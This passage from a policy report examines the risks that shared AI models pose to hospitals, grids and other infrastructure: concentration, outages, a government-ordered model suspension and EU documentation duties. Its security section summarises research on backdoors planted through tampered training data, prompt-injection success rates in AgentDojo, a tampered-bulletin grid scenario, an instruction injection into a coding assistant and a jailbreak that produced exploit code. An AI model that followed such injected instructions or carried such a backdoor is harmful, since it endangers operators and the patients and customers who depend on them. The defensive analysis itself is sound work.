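A check that works differently from a language model is usually more promising than a second language model. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) found that programs written by people and by commercial models tended to fail in usefully different ways. For the switching adviser, a simulator or a set of written rules would provide such a check. If the operator uses a second model, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) advises measuring the correlation between the two models' failures again whenever either model changes, because different vendors' models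 often learn from the same public data.

### Counting independent sources

Someone responsible for a whole sector also needs to know how many separate models it relies on. Economists measure concentration by squaring each source's share and adding up the results. Dividing 1 by the total gives the effective number of equal-sized sources:

*effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + …)*

Suppose five suppliers each sell prescription-checking software to 20% of a country's hospitals. The effective number of suppliers is 5. If three of them use the same model and the other two each use a different one, the models' shares are 60%, 20% and 20%. The effective number of models is 1 / (0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04), or about 2.3.

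If one of the other two suppliers won't name its model, the regulator should also calculate the result as if that supplier used the common model. The shares are then 80% and 20%, and the effective number falls to about 1.5. Both figures are optimistic because the calculation assumes that different models fail independently. The regulator can repeat the calculation for other layers, such as cloud services. If all the models run on one company's cloud, the effective number of clouds is 1.

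Shares should reflect the amount of work at risk, such as the number of prescriptions checked. A count of contracts would give a large trauma centre the same weight as a clinic with three doctors.

### The Financial Stability Board's indicators

Financial regulators have the most developed template for collecting these figures. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) lists indicators for national authorities. The board coordinates those authorities internationally but can't require them to use the indicators. The right-hand column below adapts the report's main indicators to hospitals.

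| Area | Indicators for finance | Equivalent for hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Outside suppliers | Share of AI applications that third parties implement, and share that use pre-trained models | Share of AI uses that run on an outside company's model |
| Criticality | Registers of critical AI services and their providers | Register of the uses to examine first, with the model behind each |
| Concentration | Number of critical services that depend on one provider or on closely connected providers | Number of those uses, and patients affected, for each model |
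| Substitutability | Cost and time of switching, and number of competitive providers | Time that a practice switch took |
| Importance to the system | Number of systemically important firms whose critical operations use third-party AI, and share of the sector's assets | Number of trauma centres affected, and share of beds |

The board reports British survey results that show why regulators should repeat the exercise. The three most-used model providers made up 44% of the providers that financial firms named in 2024, up from 18% in 2022. Third parties implemented 33% of AI uses, up from 17%. Regulators should also publish each provider's share, because with 44% held by the top three, the effective number of model providers could be from about 5 to 15.

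The firms rated only about 16% of their third-party AI uses as highly material. A bank can judge how much a failure would hurt it, but it may not know that its competitors rely on the same model. Only the regulator can combine the firms' answers, and it would also need the combined information to judge proposals to designate AI services as critical infrastructure. The board found that fewer than half of the authorities it surveyed collected such data every year, and none collected it more often. There was little evidence that they assessed substitutability in depth.

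Outages can reveal dependence that surveys miss. The board cites a working paper that linked ChatGPT outages to changes in trading volume and price swings. This link suggests that many traders were using ChatGPT at the same time.

### When somebody causes the failure

An attacker who tampers with something that many operators share may reach all of them with one piece of work.

**Tampered training data** can give a model a hidden flaw that appears only when a particular trigger is present. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 tampered documents were enough to plant such a flaw in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The largest model needed no more than the smallest, although it had learned from over 20 times as much data. This suggests that a large amount of good data won't protect a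 model from a small amount of bad data. It doesn't show that anyone could make a leading model give dangerous switching advice, because the flaw only made the models produce nonsense and today's leading models are much larger. Thapa and colleagues point out that a model with a hidden flaw may pass normal testing, since the tests are unlikely to contain the trigger.

Hostile instructions can also reach a model through a document or email that it reads. In AgentDojo, a 2024 test of AI agents by researchers at ETH Zurich and elsewhere, such instructions succeeded against the best agents in fewer than 25% of cases. A program that screened for attacks reduced this to 8%. Newer models resist much better, but an average success rate doesn't show whether failures happen together. If the assistants at 500 grid companies read the same tampered bulletin, an 8% rate suggests that about 40 would follow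 its instructions. But if all 500 run on the same model, it is more likely that nearly all or nearly none would.

Using different models offers limited protection against shared failures. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) explains that different models can still fail together if they all rely on the same corrupted evidence. For example, two models may both wrongly approve a switching plan if they check it against the same false network diagram.

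Compromised shared software has already caused widespread harm without AI. In 2020, about 18,000 customers of the American company SolarWinds received an update that attackers had tampered with. The US government later said that the attackers had gone on to break into far fewer organisations, about 100 companies and nine federal agencies. AI products add more shared software, including libraries that connect models to other programs. A digital signature can confirm where such software came from, but Thapa and colleagues warn that it doesn't prove the software will behave safely.

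### The CSIRO framework and its grid example

An August 2026 framework by Thapa and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, divides the security risk into five parts and describes how each makes the others worse. They apply it to the grid scenario in which an assistant consults a document that an attacker has altered. A conventional analysis would label the pieces separately, for example as data poisoning or operator deception, without explaining how they combine to threaten the whole grid.

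| Part of the framework | In the grid example | What could interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| New capabilities | AI helps the attacker to tailor the deception | Tests against realistic attacks |
| Ways in | The false document arrives through a trusted source | Records of who changed each document |
| Spread between systems | Other tools reuse the false information | A map of which tools share each source |
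| Control | A tired engineer accepts plausible advice | Limits on what the assistant may propose |
| Ability to respond | Operator and supplier are unsure who must act | An agreed plan and a practised fallback |

The framework helps find places to interrupt a chain of events but gives no probabilities, though an operator can add rough ones. If the assistant repeats the false advice half the time and the engineer accepts it one time in five, a successful alteration leads to an unsafe switching action one time in ten. During a storm, the engineer may be busier and accept it half the time, which raises the chance to one in four. An attacker would choose the storm, so the operator should use the one-in-four figure.

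Of the five parts, spread between systems has the fewest sources and new capabilities has the most, with 157. Thapa and colleagues caution that these counts measure how much people have published, not how often incidents happen.

They also propose measuring the time from the first unsafe behaviour until someone contains it, including the time needed to confirm an alert, understand it and get approval to act. If several operators share a model, the measurement should continue until all of them are safe. A hospital that discovers a dangerous error in an hour protects its own patients, but other hospitals may keep making the same error until the supplier tells them.

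### CrowdStrike, and the case for repairing a shared model once

On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software. No attacker or AI model was involved. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Researchers at the University of California San Diego later found signs of disruption at 759 American hospitals, about a third of those they could check.

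The CrowdStrike outage affected less than 1% of all Windows computers, but it did great damage because the company's customers included many airlines, hospitals and other large organisations. The share of machines affected therefore understates how much the world depended on CrowdStrike, which is another reason to weight a concentration measure by the work at risk.

Defenders of shared models can reply that a provider needs to repair a shared model only once. Somebody had to restart and repair many of the crashed computers individually, whereas the provider of a hosted model can correct it for every customer in its own data centres. A large provider can also afford more testers and security staff than 200 hospitals with a model each. The Financial Stability Board acknowledges that well-resourced suppliers can improve resilience, and that using too many suppliers can make a firm's systems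 harder to manage.

Sharing one better-tested model can reduce the average harm. Suppose 200 hospitals each use a separate model, and each model has a 5% chance of developing a dangerous fault in a given year. On average, ten hospitals a year are affected. If they all share one model with a 2.5% chance, the average falls to five.

However, a fault in the shared model affects all 200 hospitals at once, about once in 40 years. If the health system can cope with trouble at up to 20 hospitals at a time, such a fault would overwhelm it. With separate, independent models, more than 20 hospitals would have a fault in the same year only about once in 860 years. Real models share some mistakes, so the advantage of separate models would be smaller in practice. A shared model therefore suits work where errors cause scattered harm that hospitals can absorb, and is much riskier where hospitals rely on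 one another for help.

Somebody also has to notice a fault before the provider can fix it with a single repair, and a model that leaves an allergy out of one letter in 10,000 may run for months before anyone does. The provider can't repair copies that operators have downloaded or take back a dose that a patient has already received.

Updates meant to fix or protect systems can also cause them to fail. CrowdStrike's faulty update was meant to improve protection, and it reached customers quickly because fast delivery helps against new attacks. The company later introduced staged releases, in which a small group receives an update first. Staged releases would also work for models, but the first stage has to last long enough for rare errors to appear. If ten hospitals that each send 200,000 letters a year get a new version first, they produce about 5,500 letters a day. To have a 95% chance of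 seeing at least one instance of an error that occurs in one letter in 10,000, the provider would have to wait five or six days, and then allow more time for somebody to notice it.

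## Preparing for the loss or change of a model

While a provider repairs a fault in a shared model, every operator that relies on the model has to work without it. An operator can also lose a working model because the provider retires it or a government forbids access. These events differ greatly in how long they last and how much warning operators get, so each needs its own preparation.

| Event | Example | Length | Reach |
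|---|---|---|---|
| Short outage | OpenAI, 23 July 2026 | 6 hours 42 minutes | Some users of ChatGPT and of products built on OpenAI's models |
| Silent change in behaviour | Bugs in Anthropic's systems, August–September 2025 | Several weeks | 16% of requests to one model in the worst hour |
| Planned retirement | OpenAI's Codex models, March 2023 | Permanent, after about three days' notice | Developers who used them |
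| Withdrawal by a company or government | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Nearly 19 days | All customers worldwide |

### Short outages

Providers publish their uptime, the percentage of time that a service is available. An uptime of 99.5% still allows 3.6 hours of outage in a 30-day month, and 99.9% allows about 43 minutes.

Anthropic's programming interface, which suppliers use to build Claude into their products, had an uptime of about 99.05% over the 90 days to late April 2026, or roughly 20 lost hours. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) calls this substandard for business software. By late August, Anthropic (2026) was reporting 99.46%, or just under 12 lost hours in 90 days. OpenAI's interface had an uptime of 99.94% in early September, or 1.3 lost hours, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*.

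Published uptime figures can understate how long a service was disrupted. OpenAI counts each minute of a partial outage, which affects a fairly small share of users, as only 0.3 minutes of downtime, so 3.6 hours of reported downtime could mean 12 hours of partial outages. *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) explains this method and analyses the incident reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI published up to August 2024. Half of the incidents affecting the programming interfaces ended within 1.23 hours at OpenAI and 0.77 hours at Anthropic. The averages were higher, at 2.56 and 2.81 hours, because a few incidents lasted much longer. Half of the gaps between incidents were shorter than about two days.

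About 6% of OpenAI's incidents and 8% of Anthropic's lasted more than a day. Most of these must have been minor, since the recorded outages of Anthropic's interface over 14 months added up to only 28 hours. Incidents were most common between 8 am and 4 pm Pacific time, or late afternoon until after midnight in Germany. A hospital has fewer staff to take over during those hours.

These services have grown a great deal since 2024, and users now report serious trouble more often. The monitoring company Ookla counted days on which users' complaints about an AI service exceeded ten times the usual number. It found six such days across four services in early 2025 and 51 in early 2026, 39 of them for Claude, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. User growth probably explains part of the increase, because a service with more users gets more complaints from the same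 fault.

Two incidents in July 2026, described by OpenAI (2026), show why an operator shouldn't return to a model as soon as it starts working again. On 23 July, a failure during network maintenance at one of OpenAI's infrastructure providers disrupted traffic. Service began to recover after three and a half hours, but the provider's automatic defences against malicious traffic then caused a second disruption. Two days later, a faulty configuration update caused 51 minutes of errors. Service returned for an hour and a half, then failed again for 34 minutes.

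A second model from the same provider offers little protection. On 23 November 2026, errors affected Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and several other Claude models for 78 minutes (IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026)). A second provider helps more, but less than it would if the two providers' failures were independent. In early September, OpenAI and Anthropic reported uptimes of 99.64% and 99.4% for their chatbots. At those rates, independent failures would overlap for about three minutes in 90 days. On 3 September alone, the two companies had incidents open at the same time for 78 minutes. Neither chatbot was down for everyone, but an operator that had planned for three minutes of overlap would have been badly wrong. Notebookcheck found no confirmed explanation, although many reports attributed the incidents to a shared Microsoft data centre region.

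Chu and colleagues saw no correlation between different providers' outages in the older data, but their counts are too small to rule one out. ChatGPT had an outage on about 11% of all days, but on seven of the 29 days (24%) when Claude had one.

### Silent changes and planned retirements

A model can change its behaviour while the provider's status page shows normal service. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley gave GPT-4 the same programming problems in March and June 2023. The share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the later version put formatting marks around its code. A person would have ignored the marks, but a product that ran the code automatically would have stopped working.

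A provider can also degrade a model by accident. In August and early September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's systems made some of its models give worse answers, and the company took weeks to find the causes. An operator that asks a product standard questions every week, as part of keeping its inventory current, may notice such a change. The operator should decide in advance how bad the answers must get before staff stop using the product, because it may be some time before anyone can explain the change.

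A model's retirement is easier to plan for if the provider gives enough notice. In July 2023, OpenAI announced that it would shut down several older models, including text-davinci-003, the following January. Earlier that year, it had given users of its Codex programming models about three days' notice, though it kept the models available to researchers. An operator should add up the time needed to choose a replacement, repeat its tests, train staff and get approval. If the total is four months, a contract with 60 days' notice would leave the operator without a tested model for about two months.

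### The suspension of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of partners that used it to defend computer systems.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone that day. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

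Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, did not explain in his letter why the restrictions were necessary. He cited powers over new technologies essential to national security, and over exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of the powers novel, because the department had advised that remote access to cloud software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

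Officials told Anthropic they were worried about a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces this concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), describing the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. The company argued that recalling models over such narrow jailbreaks would halt all new releases by leading developers if the same standard applied to everyone. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but said they should do so through a transparent process set out in law. In later tests, less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities.

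Those tests came from the company whose product was at stake, and the government has published little evidence to compare them with. The government had some reason to worry. As Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Anthropic itself had argued that its first Mythos model was too dangerous to release broadly. But customers had no published standard they could use to predict the order or how long it would last. According to S&P Global (2026), a senior official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to.

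On 26 June, the department allowed selected American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts their number at over 100. They included operators of critical infrastructure, so American operators could regain access before foreign ones. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud waited a little longer.

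An operator should treat a model that returns after a suspension as a new version and retest it. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. When the product blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users found the model more restricted in coding and basic biology.

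There is little evidence of harm to essential services. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss stunted the cyber capabilities of American allies, so some defenders probably had fewer tools for finding weaknesses. Neither Anthropic's statements nor the reports by Bove and Kahn mention a hospital, railway or grid company that had to interrupt a service. These sources are mainly about policy and the AI industry, so they could have left out a local disruption.

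Fable 5 had also been available for only three days when it disappeared, so few operators could have come to rely on it. The same order against a two-year-old model built into hundreds of products could do far more damage. An operator can reduce this risk by waiting before moving an essential function to a new model, and by keeping the previous model tested and ready.

Uptime figures do not cover this kind of loss. Anthropic's figure of 99.46% is for a 90-day period that included the whole suspension, but for anyone who needed Fable 5, uptime over those 90 days was below 80%.

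### Orders to remove a model

A government can also forbid certain organisations to use a model that others can still use. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use them for every lawful purpose, because it wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In early March, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Kahn reports that this designation barred defence contractors from using the models in government contracts, and that Anthropic challenged it in court.

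Such a ban can affect organisations that have no part in the dispute. Suppose a company sells maintenance software to both the military and a railway. If it has to remove a model from the military version, it may replace the model in the railway's version as well, because maintaining two versions costs more. The railway would then get a model it had never tested.

Downloading a model doesn't protect an operator from a ban. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models with downloadable weights. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), they warned that removing these models later would take years and recommended keeping them out of sensitive infrastructure. Their estimate isn't a measurement. Replacing a model in one product might take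 a few weeks, but an operator that has trained a model further on its own records and built other tools around it would have to repeat much of that work.

### What users do when a model disappears

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the ban late that month. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. It reported that the Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered.

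*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a larger study by the same economists that replaced the earlier paper, reached a different conclusion. It covers more than 36,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub. The ban had no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced programmers, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days after the ban, and the quality of their work improved. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been slowing novices down with wrong answers that they struggled to correct.

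The study is weak evidence that operators could easily do without today's models, which write much better code. It covers only four working days after the ban and only public projects, and other AI tools remained available. Its evidence that people evaded the ban is probably more relevant now. Both versions of the study report signs that Italians quickly turned to tools that disguise a user's location. If a hospital's approved model disappears, some staff will probably try a chatbot on their own phones. The hospital's fallback plan should therefore state which other tools staff may use and with what data.

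### When a power cut disables the tools for recovery

Pendleton and colleagues point out that infrastructure companies increasingly rely on AI, while AI itself relies on electricity, water, data centres and telecommunications. They also expect AI to displace workers gradually, which would leave people fewer opportunities to intervene.

In a large power cut, these dependencies could form a loop. Suppose the grid company's switching adviser runs in a provider's data centre:

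1. A storm disconnects several major lines. The control room switches to its generator, and the provider's data centre is far away and unaffected.
2. Telephone exchanges and phone masts in the area run on batteries. A damaged cable or an exhausted battery cuts the control room off from the adviser.
3. Engineers go back to written procedures. If they are out of practice, they take longer to plan each switching step.
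4. More batteries run out during the delay, so the control room can't reach its repair crews. This slows the work further.

Suppose the engineers can restore power in six hours with the adviser but need ten without it, and the phone batteries last eight hours. If the company lost the adviser, it would also lose its phones two hours before the power was due back. This example is hypothetical but realistic. During the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, mobile networks failed in many places as backup batteries ran out.

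The company can break the loop if its staff can restore power without the adviser before the batteries run out. It could also keep a small model in the control room, give crews radios with their own power supply, or install larger batteries. Radios help whatever causes the delay, so they may be the best purchase even for a company that is mainly worried about AI.

### Hosted and downloaded models

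| Event | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Short outage | The provider makes the repair and the operator waits | The operator needs spare machines and people who can repair them |
| Silent change | The provider can change the model at any time | The weights stay the same until the operator replaces them |
| Planned retirement | The operator has to move by the provider's date | The model keeps working, but nobody may fix new flaws |
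| Withdrawal | Access can end the same day | The copy keeps running, but the law may forbid its use |
| Power cut or lost connection | The operator needs a working link to a distant data centre | The model can run on local backup power |

A downloaded model gives an operator more control over most of these events, but also makes the operator responsible for keeping it running. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that infrastructure was the main cause of incidents with language models at Microsoft. A hospital with two IT staff is unlikely to run such infrastructure more reliably than Microsoft.

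It may be better to use a hosted model for normal work and keep a smaller downloaded one as a fallback. Notebookcheck observes that models small enough for ordinary devices don't match the quality of large hosted ones, but are still useful when the provider is unreachable. The fallback could handle fewer tasks. For the switching adviser, it might only find the right written procedure and leave the recommendation to the engineer.

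### Measuring substitutability

Operators often claim that they could manage without a model, and the only good way to find out is to try. In a **timed drill**, someone disconnects the model without warning the staff who use it, and the organisers record how long staff take to notice and to switch to the fallback. They then measure how much of the normal work staff complete and how many mistakes they make. The two times go into the ranking rule, which compares them with the time until harm.

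A drill should last long enough for work to pile up:

*backlog = (tasks arriving per hour − tasks staff can do per hour) × hours without the model*

The distributor that halved its order-entry team could now serve at most about 12% of its customers by hand, judging by its workload before it adopted Choco's software. Suppose a similar firm receives 100 orders an hour and can process 12 by hand. ChatGPT had elevated errors for 4 hours and 24 minutes on 25 November 2026 (IsAIDownNow, *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026*, 2026). If the firm lost its model completely for that long, it would build up a backlog of about 390 orders. If staff and software together could process 130 orders an hour once service returned, clearing the backlog while new orders kept arriving would take another 13 hours. The firm should decide in advance whose orders staff will enter first, and hospitals would be a sensible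 choice.

Most drills can last a few hours, but some should be longer because a model may be withdrawn for weeks. A hospital could have one ward write its discharge letters without the tool for three weeks, which would reveal the effects of fatigue with tolerable disruption. For dangerous work, such as switching operations on the power grid, drills should begin in a training simulator. At least one drill should cut the network connection as well as the model, because staff may otherwise look up the written procedures online. Operators also need to repeat their drills, because a fallback that fails a quarter of the time could still succeed ten times in a row.

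**A second model** counts as a substitute only if the operator has tested it on its own saved cases, with instructions written for that model. The operator should also pay for reserved capacity, because other customers will switch to the same model during a large outage. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to check data restrictions, promises to customers and sector rules before they switch. It also recommends finding any software that still sends requests to the suspended model, and recording which substitute they used and when. Some products switch models automatically, so even a short outage can leave an operator running on an untested model without knowing it.

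How easily a model can be replaced also depends on whether **staff keep the skill** to do the task themselves. The evidence from colonoscopy is mixed on whether people lose a skill after a few months of using AI, and it doesn't cover years of use. An operator could require at least two people on every shift to have done the task without AI within the past three months, and check the quality of that work. This takes up some of the time the model saves, so it makes sense to start with the uses whose failure would do the most harm.

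**Contract terms** can provide time and information. The most useful ones require the supplier to:

- give enough notice of a retirement for the operator to test a replacement;
- keep the model version fixed, or announce changes before they happen;
- report outages and known errors within a stated time;
- name the backup model and let the operator refuse it;
- return the operator's data and instructions in a form that another product can use.

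The supplier can't promise more than the model provider has promised it, so the operator should also ask to see the provider's terms. Payments for missed uptime are usually worth little to a hospital, because they refund part of the monthly fee regardless of the harm caused. No contract would have kept Fable 5 running in June. Mondaq notes that European users had no notice or recourse, and recommends contracts that make it easier to leave. Such terms are only useful to an operator that has an alternative, so it should complete its drills and test a second model before it negotiates.

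## Obtaining evidence from model providers

An operator can learn some facts about a model only from the companies that make and sell it, however thorough the operator's own tests and drills are. Five kinds of evidence matter most.

| Evidence | A useful question | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| Known limits | For which tasks, languages or kinds of input is the model unreliable? | Model provider and supplier |
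| Test results | How many cases did you test, on which version, and how many failed? | Supplier, for the finished product |
| Change notices | What will change, when, and which of your tests got worse? | Model provider, through the supplier |
| Incident reports | Which other customers had this problem, and when did you learn of it? | Both |
| Security evidence | Who has tried to break into the product or mislead the model, and what worked? | Both |

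Numerical answers are much more useful than assurances such as "rigorously tested". For example, a hospital can apply the 3/*n* rule to a supplier's test counts.

Security evidence is the hardest kind for operators to replace with their own tests. *The Invisible Backbone*, a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes an attack on Amazon's coding assistant in July 2025. The attacker put malicious instructions into the official product, which had 964,000 installations, and only a syntax error kept the instructions from running. A customer who tested the quality of the code the assistant wrote would probably not have noticed the attack.

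### The duty to document a model

EU law requires model providers to hand over some of this evidence, but usually not to the operator. The current text of the AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 53*, requires providers to keep technical documentation that includes their testing process and results. They must show it on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers.

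The model provider must also give separate documents to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. These documents must give the companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. Choco could therefore ask OpenAI for them, but a food distributor that buys Choco's product could not. A hospital that builds its own tool on a model can also ask the model provider directly.

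The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, which are mostly descriptive. They include the model's intended tasks, release date, size, licence and acceptable uses, and some information about its data. They do not include failure rates, past incidents or advance notice of changes. A supplier could reasonably argue that understanding a model's limitations requires knowing how often it fails. The model provider could reply that it has supplied the minimum and that the law protects its trade secrets.

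Models with open licences and public weights are exempt from these documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. A hospital that downloads a small model as a fallback may therefore get less documentation than it has for the hosted model it normally uses.

The Commission published the Code of Practice in July 2025. Model providers that sign it promise to send the documents to companies building on their models within 14 days of a request, unless they have a legitimate reason for delay, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission could begin enforcing the underlying legal duties on 2 August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

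The Code is voluntary, and a recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, states that such codes do not grant a presumption of conformity. CSET (2025) wrote that regulators would presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act, but the regulation is newer and more authoritative, so it should prevail. A company that signs the Code makes a promise about how it manages risk, which an operator shouldn't accept as evidence that the model works.

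### Extra duties for the most capable models

Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Code's safety chapter explains how. According to CSET, it names four risks that providers must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
- loss of human control over the model;
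- use of the model in cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

Disruption of essential services is not one of the four listed risks. An attack on a power station would come under cyberattacks, and providers must also look for other risks to public health and safety. But none of the four covers a model that sometimes puts the wrong dose in a letter. The provider also decides how much risk is acceptable, although it must do so in advance.

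The results go into a report for the AI Office. Signatories only have to publish a summary in limited circumstances, and CSET criticises this because it reduces outside scrutiny. An operator may therefore rely on a model without seeing any of its detailed safety report.

The EU's code of practice covers harm to infrastructure more fully once it has happened. A provider that has signed the code must report to the AI Office within two days if its model has led to a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach is five days. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that the duty also covers disruption that the model is reasonably suspected of causing, so the provider can't wait for proof.

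The word "irreversible" could exclude many serious failures. Suppose bad switching advice from a model cuts off a city's electricity for six hours, and hospitals have to run on generators overnight. The model provider's lawyers could argue that the two-day deadline doesn't apply because the power came back.

After the first report, the provider must send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists what must be reported, including a timeline, the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the root cause. Signatories must also give users and other companies a clear way to report incidents to them. An operator should find that channel before an incident occurs, and keep the logs that the provider will ask for.

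These reports go to regulators. If ten other grid companies use the same model for advice, the reporting duty doesn't require the provider to warn them. Operators should ask for such warnings in their contracts.

### Which uses count as high-risk

The AI Act sets further requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including risk management, human oversight and technical documentation. A system can be high-risk because Annex III lists its use, or because it is part of a product covered by the laws in Annex I. The critical-infrastructure entry in Annex III covers safety components used to manage critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. It leaves out healthcare, manufacturing, food and most of transport.

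| Sector | In the critical-infrastructure entry? | Other routes |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Electricity, gas and heating | Few |
| Transport | Road traffic only | Separate laws for vehicles, railways, ships and aircraft |
| Manufacturing | No | Machinery law, which will get its own AI requirements |
| Healthcare | No | Medical device law, and an Annex III entry on emergency calls and triage |
| Food supply | No | None specific to food |

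Omitting food is hard to justify given the possible harm. A mistake in a hospital's food order can kill a patient with an allergy, but an ordering system would not normally be classed as high-risk.

Even in energy, only safety components count. The July amendments exclude AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, efficiency or convenience, but a system still counts if its failure would endanger health and safety. The switching adviser should probably count because bad advice could electrocute someone working on the line, though a supplier might describe it as user assistance since an engineer makes the decision. A tool that finds old maintenance reports probably wouldn't count.

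The amendments also postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards were late. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 anyway. The regulation doesn't specify whether replacing the underlying model is a significant change. If it isn't, a product launched in November 2027 could switch models repeatedly without ever becoming subject to the high-risk rules. A grid company that buys an adviser before the deadline should write equivalent duties into the contract.

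Machinery is now treated separately, and the Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery law, to apply by August 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, manufacturers should then not have to assess the same safety component under two laws. This could save a lot of work, but a factory can't yet tell a supplier exactly what the new requirements will be.

### A medical device built on someone else's model

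In EU law, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as recommending treatments or doses. A tool that only tidies the wording of letters would probably not qualify. An independent body must assess the riskier kinds of medical device software before they go on sale.

Suppose a company sells software that uses a hosted general-purpose model to recommend doses of a blood thinner. As the manufacturer, the company is responsible for the device's safety. The model provider then releases a new version that is better on average but misreads kidney test results reported in an unusual unit. As a result, the software recommends doses that are far too high for some patients with weak kidneys.

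1. **The model provider** updates its documentation. It never tested doses of this drug, because it sells the model for general use, and Annex XII doesn't require it to warn the manufacturer in advance.
2. **The manufacturer** tested the device with the old version. If its software calls the model by a general name, it may not know that the version has changed.
3. **The hospital** follows the instructions for use. Its doctors see plausible doses on the same screen as last week.

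Device law holds the manufacturer responsible, but meeting the duty to repeat the dosing tests before patients are exposed depends on information that only the model provider had. If a patient is injured in a serious incident, the manufacturer must report it to the device authorities, and the model provider may have to report it to the AI Office. Neither report automatically reaches companies that make other devices with the same model.

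The amended Article 25 should close part of this gap when it starts to apply to devices in August 2028. It will require the manufacturer and the model's supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the manufacturer needs to comply. Openly licensed general-purpose models are not exempt, and breaches can lead to fines.

A related rule applies when a company turns another company's finished AI system into a high-risk one. The original company must share known limitations and failure modes with the company making the change, and give it access for testing. But the original company can avoid this duty by clearly prohibiting customers from making such a change, and this prohibition is easy to add to its standard terms. A hospital should therefore ask whether the terms of every component in a device permit medical use.

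In the meantime, the hospital can require the manufacturer to use a specific dated version of the model and repeat its dosing tests before moving to another. The US Food and Drug Administration uses a similar idea. Under guidance it finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can get advance approval for a plan that describes future changes to a device and how it will test them. Such a plan works only if the manufacturer controls the changes or learns of them in time.

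### The United States

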